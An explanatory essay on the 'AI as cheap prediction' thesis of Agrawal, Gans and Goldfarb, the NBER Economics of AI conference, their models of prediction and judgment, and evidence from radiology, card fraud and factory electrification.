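# AI as cheap prediction and the NBER Economics of Artificial Intelligence conference

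## The economists, their conference and the idea of cheap prediction

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb are economists at the University of Toronto who treat recent artificial intelligence (AI) as a fall in the cost of prediction. They define prediction as using available information to generate missing information. The missing information may be about the future, such as next month's sales, or the present, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. They set out the idea in two books, *Prediction Machines* (2018) and *Power and Prediction* (2022), the second of which is about redesigning whole organisations around AI. They also helped found a conference on the economics of AI at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private, non-profit network of research economists in the United States.

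All three also work with start-ups. Agrawal founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto programme that helps young science-based companies grow. Gans is its chief economist and Goldfarb its chief data scientist. They list their other interests in disclosures attached to an NBER working paper. Agrawal and Gans receive royalties from the books, and both have used their research in paid talks and consulting. Agrawal owns shares in a number of technology companies. The lab pays Gans, who also holds equity in several start-ups and co-founded one, All Day TA. Goldfarb declares no direct conflict, but he runs a consulting company whose clients have included Microsoft, Meta and the US Federal Trade Commission, and he has invested in several AI start-ups.

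So the three economists stand to gain if firms buy AI and advice about it. This is a good reason to examine closely their evidence on how profitable AI is, but a weaker reason to distrust their claim that AI is prediction, because a grander description of the technology would probably help sell AI and advice just as well.

### From cheap arithmetic to cheap prediction

Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016), in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, gave a short version of the argument on the Harvard Business Review's website. They began with the talk of a "New Economy" in 1995, recalling that economists had mostly kept their old tools. Digital communication made it cheap to search and to communicate, so people did more of both, and more of whatever goes along with them. Machine intelligence could be analyzed the same way, by identifying the input that is getting cheaper and tracing the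 consequences.

The economists compared AI to the semiconductor, which made arithmetic cheap. Accounting and data analysis already consisted largely of arithmetic, so they became cheaper first. Then people began using arithmetic for problems they hadn't thought of as arithmetic, such as photography, which had relied on film and chemicals.

The three economists expected prediction to spread in the same way, from obvious uses such as demand forecasting to unexpected ones such as driving. Programmers had written rules for autonomous vehicles, such as "if an object approaches, slow down". These worked in a warehouse but failed on a city street, where the number of possible situations is almost endless. Engineers then fitted cars with cameras, radar and other sensors, recorded millions of miles of human driving, and had the machine predict what a human driver would do.

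A falling price also changes what other things are worth. When a good gets cheaper, its complements (the things people use with it) gain value, and its substitutes (the things people use in its place) lose value. Cheap arithmetic raised demand for the hardware and software of digital cameras and lowered demand for film chemicals. To find the complements of prediction, the authors split any activity into five parts. For a patient who sees a doctor about a pain, the parts are:

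1. data: x-rays, blood tests and monitoring;
2. prediction: a diagnosis, including what would probably follow from treatment A and from treatment B;
3. judgment: weighing those results and their risks for a patient of this age, with this life and family;
4. action: giving treatment A;
5. outcome: recovery, with minor side effects.

Machine prediction substitutes for the doctor's own skill at the second step, so that skill loses value. Judgment, which means working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation, complements machine prediction and gains value. In an invented example, a treatment decision costs $100, of which $80 pays for prediction and $20 for judgment. If machines cut the cost of prediction to $5, the decision costs $25 and patients will want many more of them, each still needing $20 of judgment. The economists made a similar argument without numbers.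 With cheap diagnosis, doctors would catch more conditions early, there would be more treatments to decide on, and demand would grow for ethical reasoning and emotional support, "which are provided by humans".

Gans also posted the essay on his blog, where readers went for the weak points. If a machine can predict what a human driver would do, one of them asked, why can't it predict what people would agree is the ethical choice, and do that? Another put the difficulty more exactly. A prediction about the state of the world, such as whether the patient has a given disease, is a complement to judgment. A prediction of what a person would decide is a substitute for it. The self-driving car is plainly the second kind, so the authors' own best example cuts against their conclusion. They had half conceded the point, writing that the line "isn't clear cut" and that some judgment tasks would turn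 into series of predictions. Their optimism about human work depends on those tasks staying a minority, and the essay has no argument that they will. (The authors later built a formal model of judgment.)

A third reader brought up the supply of labour. If machines displace programmers and bankers before they displace preschool teachers, the displaced workers will compete for jobs that need empathy, and pay in those jobs may fall. This argument is sound, because when a good gets cheaper, demand for its complements rises, but their price rises only if supply doesn't grow as fast. The 2016 essay covers only demand.

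### A conference wider than its organisers' thesis

The first NBER conference on the economics of AI took place in Toronto on September 13–14, 2017. Cowen (2017), an economist who was there to comment on a paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, wrote on his blog that "many luminaries were present". They included Stiglitz, Lawrence Summers, David Autor, Susan Athey and the economic historian Joel Mokyr.

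The meeting became annual, usually in Toronto, and Catherine Tucker of MIT joined the three Toronto economists as an organiser. An undated notice, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists all four and seems from its papers to describe the 2018 meeting, also in Toronto. The 2019 meeting was held there too. According to NBER, the conference moved to Zoom in 2020 because of the pandemic, and NBER's *Conferences, Fall 2021* (2021) lists the next one as online too. NBER's listings place the 2022, 2023 and 2024 meetings in Toronto.

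The pattern broke in 2025. NBER's *Conferences and Meetings, Fall-Winter 2025* lists no Toronto meeting on AI, only a workshop at Stanford with different organisers. The original four organisers then issued a call for papers for a "10th annual" conference, to be held in Toronto on September 23–24, 2026, with a focus on China (NBER, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*). Since the 2024 meeting was the eighth, the NBER seems to count the Stanford workshop as the ninth.

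The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a US research funder, has been the steady source of money. The Creative Destruction Lab, the organisers' own start-up programme, helped to pay in 2019 and 2020. Microsoft, which sells AI, gave money in 2023 and 2024 and for the Stanford workshop.

The papers presented at the conference covered a wide range of subjects, and most did not test the cheap-prediction thesis. The 2019 meeting drew on macroeconomics, labour, development, finance, health and mechanism design (the study of how to write rules that work when people act strategically). In 2021 economists discussed pricing algorithms, the use of mobile phone data to target humanitarian aid, and what human Go players learn from a Go program. The 2022 conference leaned towards health care, and the 2023 programme included a paper on economic growth versus existential risk. By 2024 the subject was politics.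 NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists sessions on regulation, nation building and military power, with Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, as keynote speaker.

Four edited volumes have come out of these meetings. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb edited the first, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda* (2019), from the 2017 conference. Tucker joined them as an editor of the second, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: Health Care Challenges* (2024), from the 2022 conference, and the third, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the 2024 conference. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek edited the fourth, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), from the Stanford workshop.

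The conference was broad from the start, and it included disagreement with the organisers. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate, told the 2017 audience that the brain is a computer made of meat and that "there is no magic there". He thought there was little people do that computers would not eventually do too. Machines need not be inconsistent from one decision to the next, as people are. He expected robots to become far better than people at predicting emotions, and to have the breadth of view that people call wisdom. In the essay of ten months earlier, ethics and emotional support were the human complements that would gain value, but Kahneman expected machines to take over much of that work too. His talk is the last chapter of the *Agenda* volume that the three edited.

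Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones also started somewhere else. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, their chapter in the same volume, left aside the split between prediction and judgment and modelled AI as the latest stage of an automation that has been going on for at least 200 years. Their simplest model, which they took from the economist Joseph Zeira, makes output depend on many tasks. Labour does a task until somebody automates it, and capital does it afterwards. Added up over all tasks, this gives

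$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ capital, $L$ labour, $A$ the level of technology, and $\alpha$ the weight of the tasks that capital now does.

If society invests a constant share of output, capital per worker ends up growing at the same rate as output per worker. Call that rate $g_y$ and the growth rate of technology $g$. Then $g_y = g + \alpha g_y$, which rearranges to

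$$g_y = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}$$

If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent a year when $\alpha$ is one third and by 10 percent when $\alpha$ is 0.9. The growth rate rises without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. This is one simple way the "singularity" that some technologists expect could come about, and the chapter discusses that possibility, including the case in which AI automates research.

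The simple model doesn't fit the twentieth century, when automation continued but growth rates and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant for most of the period. To explain this, Aghion and colleagues used William Baumol's "cost disease". Sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products get cheaper and people don't buy enough more of them to make up for it. Spending shifts to the sectors that improve slowly, which then limit overall growth. Growth therefore depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". With Baumol's effect included, the model can produce steady growth and a capital share well below 100 percent even when nearly everything is automated. The effect can also keep growth from exploding when machines produce ideas. Whether growth explodes depends on how much the economy needs the last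 few tasks that machines can't do.

The growth model is about an economy in which capital might do almost everything. The Toronto economists asked a different question in their essay, about which decision-making skills gain value, and a manager can use the answer next year.

### From prediction machines to transformative AI

The Stanford workshop of September 18–19, 2025 was about transformative AI, meaning AI whose economic effect would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Agrawal organised it with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and NBER names Sloan and Microsoft as the funders. Brynjolfsson asked the participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume that such a technology exists. One description offered was from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written of a "country of geniuses in a data center", with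 millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds in virtually every field, each working 10 to 100 times faster.

In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explained why the research agenda had changed. The 2019 volume, they wrote, came out when commercial AI was young, and it dealt mainly with systems that were good only at particular tasks. Large language models and AI agents followed. The editors described a change from "specialized prediction machines", a phrase close to the title of Agrawal's first book on AI, to systems that might do cognitive work in general. They argued that economists needed a new research agenda for this change. They thought the technology had outgrown the earlier account, but they didn't call that account mistaken.

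Agrawal opened the workshop by reading from Kahneman's 2017 talk. In the volume's first chapter, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model AI as "genius on demand". Other chapters go well beyond prediction and judgment. Benjamin Jones examines how physical experiments and regulatory approval would hold back research even with unlimited machine intelligence, which is close to Baumol's point. Pascual Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income would approach zero in the long run. Charles Jones estimates that it would be worth spending more than 1 percent of GDP a year, and about 16 percent in the baseline case, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. The participants had been told to assume transformative AI, so their sixteen chapters are not evidence that it is coming. Agrawal and colleagues claimed only that its probability is not zero.

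Ten months later, in July 2026, Agrawal went further, this time outside the NBER. He organised the statement "We Must Act Now" with Brynjolfsson, Korinek (by then on leave at Anthropic) and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The statement was not subject to the NBER's rules for its books, which Agrawal and colleagues had to reprint in the 2019 volume. Those rules forbid policy recommendations and give the bureau's directors 45 days to object before a book is published. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that the substance of the statement is three sentences long: AI may become radically more powerful within ten years; this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster; and economists, policymakers and technology leaders must start now on the research, incentives and institutions to steer it.

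More than 200 researchers and executives signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days the list was nearing 2,000 names, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). In the organisers' release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Agrawal still described AI in terms of prediction, warning that society can't go on relying on institutions built for a "pre-high-fidelity-prediction world".

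The signatures are better evidence of how worried the profession had become than of what it expects. Hemmadi (2026), in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI’s impact must be studied*, pointed out that Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones both signed, though Acemoglu predicts that AI won't raise productivity much or soon and Jones thinks it could greatly speed up growth.

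## Radiology and card fraud as tests of prediction and human judgment

The central argument of *Prediction Machines* is that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction cheap. This argument is meaningful only if prediction and judgment can be distinguished, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) used card fraud to distinguish them in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. When a bank decides whether to approve a transaction, it uses prediction to assess whether the transaction is fraudulent, and judgment to decide how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or pay a thief. If the bank could identify every fraud with certainty, it would just refuse the frauds, but when it is in doubt, it needs to know how bad each mistake would be.

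Suppose the software puts the chance of fraud on a $100 purchase at 5 percent, and the bank bears any loss. Approving the purchase costs $5 on average. If insulting an honest customer costs the bank $2 in lost business, refusing costs $1.90 on average, and the bank should refuse. If the insult costs $20, refusing costs $19, and the bank should approve. The prediction is the same both times and the right decision is different. (The line isn't perfectly clean even here, since the cost of an insult depends on what insulted customers do next, and a bank with good records could predict some of that.)

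### A safe action and a risky one

The three economists turned this distinction into a model. The world is in one of two states. A safe action yields $S$ in either state, and a risky action yields $R$ or $r$, with $R > S > r$. In standard decision theory, people know the payoffs and are unsure only about the state. Here they also don't know the risky action's payoff in each state, which is $R$ with probability $v$ and $r$ otherwise. They can find out which only by thinking about it. This thinking is judgment, and the economists assume that only people can do it.

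An invented example shows how the parts interact. Let $R = 10$, $S = 5$ and $r = -10$. The two states are equally likely, and in each of them, independently, there is a one-half chance that the risky action pays 10. For the moment judgment costs nothing. The expected payoffs are:

| | Without judgment | With judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 5 | 6.25 |
| With perfect prediction | 5 | 7.5 |

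With neither input, the risky action is equally likely to yield 10 or −10. It yields 0 on average, so the decision maker takes the safe action and gets 5.

Perfect prediction alone does not change the decision. Someone who knows that state 1 has arrived but not what the risky action pays in it still faces a coin toss, so the safe 5 is still better.

Judgment alone helps a little. The decision maker now knows what the risky action would yield in each state, but not which state will occur. One time in four, the risky action yields 10 in both states, so the decision maker takes it. The rest of the time, it is bad in at least one state and its average payoff is 0 or less, so the decision maker takes the safe action, which yields 5. The expected payoff is $\tfrac14 \times 10 + \tfrac34 \times 5 = 6.25$.

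With both prediction and judgment, the decision maker knows the state and the risky action's payoff in that state. Half the time the risky action yields 10, and the other half the decision maker takes the safe action, which yields 5. The average payoff is therefore 7.5.

Prediction adds nothing without judgment and 1.25 with it, while judgment adds 1.25 without prediction and 2.5 with it. The two are complements because each adds more when the other is present. The gain comes from the mixed cases, where the risky action is good in one state and bad in the other, because knowing this is useless without a prediction of which state it is.

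### Where the complementarity runs out

Judgment isn't free in the full model, because thinking delays the decision. The authors measure its quality by

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda)\delta}$$

where $\lambda$ is the chance of working out a payoff in any one period, and $\delta$ is how much a payoff keeps of its value when it comes a period later. $\hat\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, and it amounts to the share of the payoff that survives the wait.

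In the example, someone with perfect prediction has only one state to think about and can expect $7.5\hat\lambda$. Someone without it, if they think at all, does best to think about one state and go on to the other only if the first looks good, which gives $\hat\lambda(3.75\hat\lambda + 2.5)$. Not thinking gives 5. If $\hat\lambda$ is below about 0.67, thinking isn't worth the wait even with perfect prediction, so everybody takes the 5. From 0.67 to about 0.87, thinking is worthwhile only with prediction, and the value of prediction rises from 0 to about 1.5 as judgment improves. Above 0.87, thinking is worthwhile with or without prediction, and the value of prediction falls towards 1.25. In this top range, prediction and judgment are substitutes at the margin because better judgment lowers the value of prediction, although having both is still better than having either alone.

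The authors summarise their result slightly differently, writing that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult. When judgment is very difficult, prediction does have no judgment to complement, but their formal proposition puts the switch from complements to substitutes where judgment is easy. A person who can easily think through every possibility in advance has less need of a machine to predict which one will happen.

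Another assumption of the model is that a judgment applies to only one decision, so every new decision needs fresh thought. With card fraud, however, a bank can decide once what an insulted customer costs, write the figure into its software and apply it to millions of transactions. Every decision then depends on a judgment the bank made only once. Agrawal and colleagues accept that people can encode judgment in machines, and they explain self-driving cars this way. Once a car can predict what is around it, writing down what it should do is fairly easy.

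Encoding matters most when there are many possible states. Agrawal and colleagues speculated that the division of work between people and machines depends on how common each state is. In the most common states, somebody already knows the right action, so a machine can take it. In the rarest, no machine can tell exactly what is happening, so the best anyone can do is follow a default, which a machine can also do. People keep the states in between, where a machine can recognise the situation but nobody has worked out the right action beforehand. Better AI can widen this middle range by recognising more situations, or shrink it if people's choices there become routine enough to program. On this argument, the most complex tasks may be easier to automate, although economists often assume that people will keep them.

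A companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), found that better prediction lowers the value of some judgment. In its model, the risky action may have a hidden benefit or a hidden cost, which only judgment can detect. For example, a retailer without a good forecast of demand won't open a branch in a new town unless somebody notices an unusual benefit, such as a site that could double as a warehouse. If a reliable forecast shows strong demand, the retailer will open the branch unless somebody notices a hidden cost, such as lost sales at its own branch nearby. Judgment is valuable when it changes the decision, so better prediction makes spotting hidden costs more valuable and spotting hidden benefits less valuable. For somebody equally good at both, better prediction raises the value of judgment only if $S - r > 2(R - S)$, that is, if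 the risky action can lose more than twice what it can gain, compared with the safe action.

In the same paper, people judge each decision worse when their attention is spread over more of them. They therefore do best to watch the decisions where judgment matters most and leave the rest to the machine, including some they would have made better themselves.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divided judgment differently. The title is Steve Jobs's phrase for computers, and their model treats both computers and AI as "cognitive tools", which they assume substitute for skill in carrying out a task. Opportunity judgment, the ability to recognise that a process could be started or improved, always complements these tools. Payoff judgment, knowing which action to take in a given situation, may or may not. The finding on opportunity judgment does not contradict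 the 2018 result on hidden opportunities, which were extra benefits of an action already being considered rather than chances to begin something or do it better. The more important change concerns payoff judgment, which is the closest thing in the new model to what the 2019 chapter called simply "judgment". A manager who read *Prediction Machines* as a promise that judgment would gain value now has to distinguish between the two kinds.

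### Ten years of forecasts about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though in the longer version quoted by Inside Story he added that it might be ten.

Agrawal and colleagues took up Hinton's forecast in their 2019 chapter without making a rival forecast about jobs. They described reading a scan as mainly prediction. A machine might give a mass in the liver a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 percent chance of not being real. Somebody must then decide whether to do a biopsy, which is costly but settles the diagnosis, by weighing the consequences of doing one or doing nothing in each of the three cases. They expected better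 prediction to lead to fewer invasive examinations. They left open whether the weighing would be done by radiologists, by doctors later in the patient's care, or by a new profession combining radiology and pathology.

Kotlikoff (2019), in *Does Prediction Machines Predict Our AI Future?*, was much blunter. In this review of the book, the Boston University economist put radiologists among the professions "headed for the dustbin". He wrote that the job title might sound as quaint as "switchboard operator" in a few decades, and that nobody could now safely choose the profession. The *Journal of Economic Literature* published the review in 2022.

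People who chose radiology anyway have done well so far. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (first published in *Works in Progress* in September 2025), reported that US diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024. She put average income at $520,000, over 48 percent higher than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cited a Medscape study that put it at $571,000 for 2025. An economist told him that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10 percent in ten years. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 openings, including 1,470 that had gone unfilled for more than 60 days. Hospitals are also short of technicians to operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to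 stop training radiologists*, put the shortage at 600 in the San Francisco Bay Area alone.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models by the time of Mousa's article. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) described tools that measure tumours and prioritise urgent scans, and some that draft preliminary interpretations. But only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, by one 2024 estimate, and in a 2025 survey just 19 percent of those who had begun trying or using it reported a high degree of success. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarised a vendor's report that hospitals, which are short of radiologists, are buying AI to add capacity rather than to replace them.

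Hinton's forecast was wrong about the need for radiologists over its first ten years, but less clearly wrong about accuracy. In 2025 he said that he had meant only image analysis. Kotlikoff's "few decades" have not yet passed, but his career advice was bad for anyone who took it in 2019.

All this is weak evidence for the Toronto economists' theory, which is about what happens when prediction gets cheap, because good machine prediction is still scarce in hospitals. Most models look for one condition in one type of image. Mousa reported that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that didn't supply the training data, and one radiologist told her of a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Among models cleared in 2024 whose makers said how many sites they had tested on, 38 percent had been tested on data from a single hospital.

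By 2010, an earlier generation of software was helping to read about 74 percent of US mammograms. Researchers had studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which adopted the software. Doctors at those seven did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. Agrawal and colleagues had reasoned that better prediction would mean fewer invasive examinations. They could still be right, because the software flagged more images without improving prediction.

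Payment rules and insurance policies have also protected radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the large US public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes on its own, and one insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Deciding how bad a machine's mistake would be is judgment in the authors' sense, and regulators and insurers have done much of it for everyone else.

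What radiologists do besides reading scans is mostly something else again. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. The rest included supervising examinations, teaching and talking to other doctors. This fits the view that a job survives when machines take over one of its tasks, but little of that work consists of weighing payoffs. (One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read images. For them the 36 percent is far too low.)

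AI has also given radiologists a new task that the theory doesn't predict. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford said that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check which of its findings are real. He told Knowable Magazine that even a machine more reliable than a skilled radiologist would make some mistakes that people wouldn't. Deciding whether a spot on a scan is real is prediction, the human skill that was supposed to lose value, but for now machines are creating extra demand for it.

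People also don't always check a machine's output well. In a 2004 trial, breast specialists who saw a computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group reading the same films without prompts found 68 percent. The 2018 paper assumed that the reliability of the machine and the quality of human judgment don't affect each other. The trial casts doubt on that assumption, although it tested how well people spot tumours, not how they weigh payoffs.

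The radiology figures best support a simpler part of the argument, that people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. Americans' use of imaging grew by 60 percent from 2000 to 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Caseloads rose by another 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage explain some of this growth, so not all of it is due to cheaper scans, let alone to AI.

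A sharper test would compare specialties. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models, while thyroid and spine imaging have few. If the theory is right, pay for reading scans should fall where the software becomes good, and pay for deciding what to do about them should rise. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist, warned in Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) that autonomous AI could change incomes sharply now that most breast imagers are paid by volume of work.

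### Whether everything is prediction

Kotlikoff's more basic complaint was that *Prediction Machines* never clearly defines AI. The book says that the current generation of AI provides "tools for prediction and little else", and he thought this was a risky claim to make about something it hadn't defined. He defined AI roughly as any set of tools for making, storing and retrieving calculations and using them to guide machines and people.

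Kotlikoff then listed useful automation that involves no prediction. Early satellite navigation worked out the shortest route from a map. Shop scanners record exactly what a customer has bought. In Chinese cities nearly everybody pays by phone, which lets the tax authorities see what street vendors earn. He argued that if this spread to a country like Russia, the government could collect far more tax and cut its 34 percent payroll tax. He expected this to matter more to the world economy than driverless vehicles. But he acknowledged that the authors "may very well be right" about new work in AI.

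Kotlikoff's definition of AI includes pocket calculators, so his examples are weak evidence against a claim about recent AI. Agrawal and colleagues also wrote in their 2019 chapter that the rule-based systems of the 1960s and 1970s "are not prediction technologies", and the old route finder belongs with those systems. Kotlikoff is still right, though, that a firm or government that looks only for things to predict may overlook automation that is worth more.

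The authors define prediction as using information one has to generate information one lacks, which is too broad. The old route finder did exactly that when it took a map and produced a route the driver didn't know. An adding machine would qualify too. To exclude them, prediction has to mean something narrower, such as inferring an answer from examples, with some chance of being wrong. This narrower definition makes the claim about AI informative, because it implies that AI will need relevant data, that it will do worse where examples are scarce, and that people will have to consider the consequences of errors. The radiology models that perform worse in unfamiliar hospitals fit that description well.

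Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) argued in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* that systems that write and draw are also prediction engines, and that their success depends on good data and good judgment. They again used card fraud as an example. Agrawal had explained the reasoning a few months earlier in a podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024). ChatGPT builds its answers by repeatedly predicting the next word. Translation software learns from pairs of documents and predicts how a new sentence would read in the other language. Producing scientific hypotheses also becomes prediction if a machine ranks possible combinations of known facts by their chance of success.

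Prediction is a fair description of how these systems work, but a much less informative description of what they can do. A machine that repeatedly predicts the next word of a competent report produces a competent report, and so replaces writing, which few people would have called prediction beforehand. If every task counts as prediction once machines learn it, no machine could ever show that AI does more than predict. The advice to invest in judgment would then only mean investing in whatever machines can't do yet.

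The claim can be tested only if its proponents define judgment in advance. Agrawal did so in the interview, where he said there had been "zero advance in machines having judgment" and explained judgment as putting weights on the costs of different mistakes. That definition makes the claim specific enough to be proved wrong, and people disagree about whether machines can supply those weights. But in the same conversation he also counted as judgment a scientist's choice of what to invent and an accountant's choice of what to calculate. These choices are closer to the opportunity judgment of the 2025 paper, and they are much harder to specify in advance than the cost of insulting a customer.

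## Factory electrification and the redesign of whole systems

A bank can use a better fraud prediction the day it arrives, because approving one card payment changes little else that the bank does. Hospitals find it harder. Some, including SickKids in Toronto, use AI in triage, where staff predict how serious each emergency patient's condition is. If triage starts sending more patients for a particular test, the hospital has to staff that test differently. If the AI can predict heart attacks well enough, doctors should skip the test and start treatment.

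Avi Goldfarb gave this example in the University of Toronto interview *Power and prediction*, where he also explained why the three economists wrote their second book. When they wrote *Prediction Machines*, they had expected a revolution, and they saw one at Google, Amazon and a few other companies. But by 2021 most of the businesses they dealt with had found only incremental uses for AI, with no effect on profits. The economists considered whether AI mattered less than they had thought, but decided that it mattered as much as steam and electricity and that firms had yet to reorganise around it. Their second book, *Power and Prediction*, came out in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT.

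### From line shafts to separate motors

The book's main historical case is the electrified factory, which Devine (1983) described in detail in *From Shafts to Wires*. Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows alongside them. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

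Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. For years, most of them put a motor where the steam engine had been. In 1895, a Connecticut textile mill ran 1,700 looms through shafts and belts from two motors in the basement, next to the engines they had replaced. Around 1900, steam still provided about 80 percent of the power for driving machinery. Electricity had overtaken it by 1920 and reached about 78 percent in 1929.

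The large productivity gains came late. In Devine's figures, output per hour of labour in US manufacturing rose by 28 percent in the twenty years to 1919, and by 72 percent in the next ten. By then many machines had their own motors, and engineers could design the factory around the work instead of around the shafts. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) listed the benefits in a set of slides: flexible placement of machines, lighter single-storey buildings, and modular production.

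Goldfarb tells a shorter version in Technology Policy Institute's *Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics*, in which the first electrified factories replaced the engine with a motor and "changed nothing else", and people spent the next 40 years working out what electricity was good for. Devine's history is more complicated. In 1891 steam was still cheaper than electricity for plants that needed a lot of power, so price explains some of the delay. By the mid to late 1890s manufacturers were already building plants with different power layouts, and engineers were urging them to give each group of machines its own short shaft and motor. The timing of the productivity jump also doesn't prove that redesign caused it, though engineers and factory owners of the period gave redesign much of the credit.

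### Point, application and system solutions

*Power and Prediction* sorts uses of AI by how much else has to change. A point solution improves an existing decision and leaves the rest of the organisation unchanged, like the motor that turned the old shafts. An application solution makes a new decision or product possible, also without changes elsewhere, like a machine tool with a built-in motor. A system solution is worthwhile only when an organisation redesigns connected decisions together, as in the single-storey factory.

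A home insurer that predicts losses better can charge each household a more accurate premium, which is a point solution. But if it can also predict what will go wrong in which house, it can try to prevent the loss. Suppose a house has a 1 percent chance each year of an electrical fire that would cost $200,000. The insurer expects to pay out $2,000 a year and charges $2,200. If a monitoring service costing $200 a year cut the chance of fire to 0.25 percent, the insurer's expected cost would fall to $700, including the monitoring, and it could charge $1,000. The customer would save $1,200 a year, and the insurer's expected profit would rise from $200 to $300.

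But premium income would fall by more than half. Underwriters, whose skill in pricing risk used to be central to the business, would matter less, as would claims staff, who would have fewer fires to assess. Sales staff on commission would earn less. Engineers and whoever runs the monitoring would gain influence. A company that judges its managers by premium income could easily reject the more profitable plan, while a start-up with no underwriting department to protect might adopt it.

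Better prediction can also replace fixed rules, which people often adopt because they can't tell one case from another. During the pandemic everybody had to keep apart because nobody knew who was infectious. The three economists helped set up rapid workplace testing so that only people who tested positive would have to stay home. According to The European's *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, other rules, on privacy, data security and even waste disposal, got in the way. The economists worked with twelve Canadian firms to rework these rules so that testing could replace distancing, and more than 2,000 organisations eventually took part.

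AI can also change who has the authority to make decisions. A doctor who diagnoses a patient usually also decides on the treatment, partly because the same person has both skills. If a machine makes the diagnosis, someone else can supply the judgment about treatment. Goldfarb thinks AI could "supercharge nurses", since diagnosis is a large part of what separates a doctor's training from a nurse's. AI could equally centralise power, because head office can write one judgment into software and apply it everywhere. Which one happens depends on law, bargaining and who is already in charge.

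People who stand to lose from a change will resist it. Goldfarb said that when Major League Baseball brought in a machine to call balls and strikes, the opposition came from the superstars, because umpires had been giving the best hitters a smaller strike zone and the best pitchers a larger one.

### The Between Times after 2022

The authors call the period after people see a technology's potential and before they widely adopt it the Between Times. Their evidence that AI was in this period included a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms, few of which used AI, and a 2020 report by Boston Consulting Group and MIT, in which only about 10 percent of firms reported benefits from their spending on AI. These findings are consistent with AI following the same path as electricity, but they are equally consistent with AI being a disappointment.

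Later research distinguishes the two better because it follows what happens after adoption. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found a J-curve, in which AI lowered productivity and profits at first and raised performance later. Older businesses suffered most, which fits the theory of system redesign, since an old factory has more to rearrange. But an initial drop isn't always followed by a recovery. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, cite research on electronic medical records in which hospitals without many health-IT workers nearby had higher costs and little benefit even six years after adopting them.

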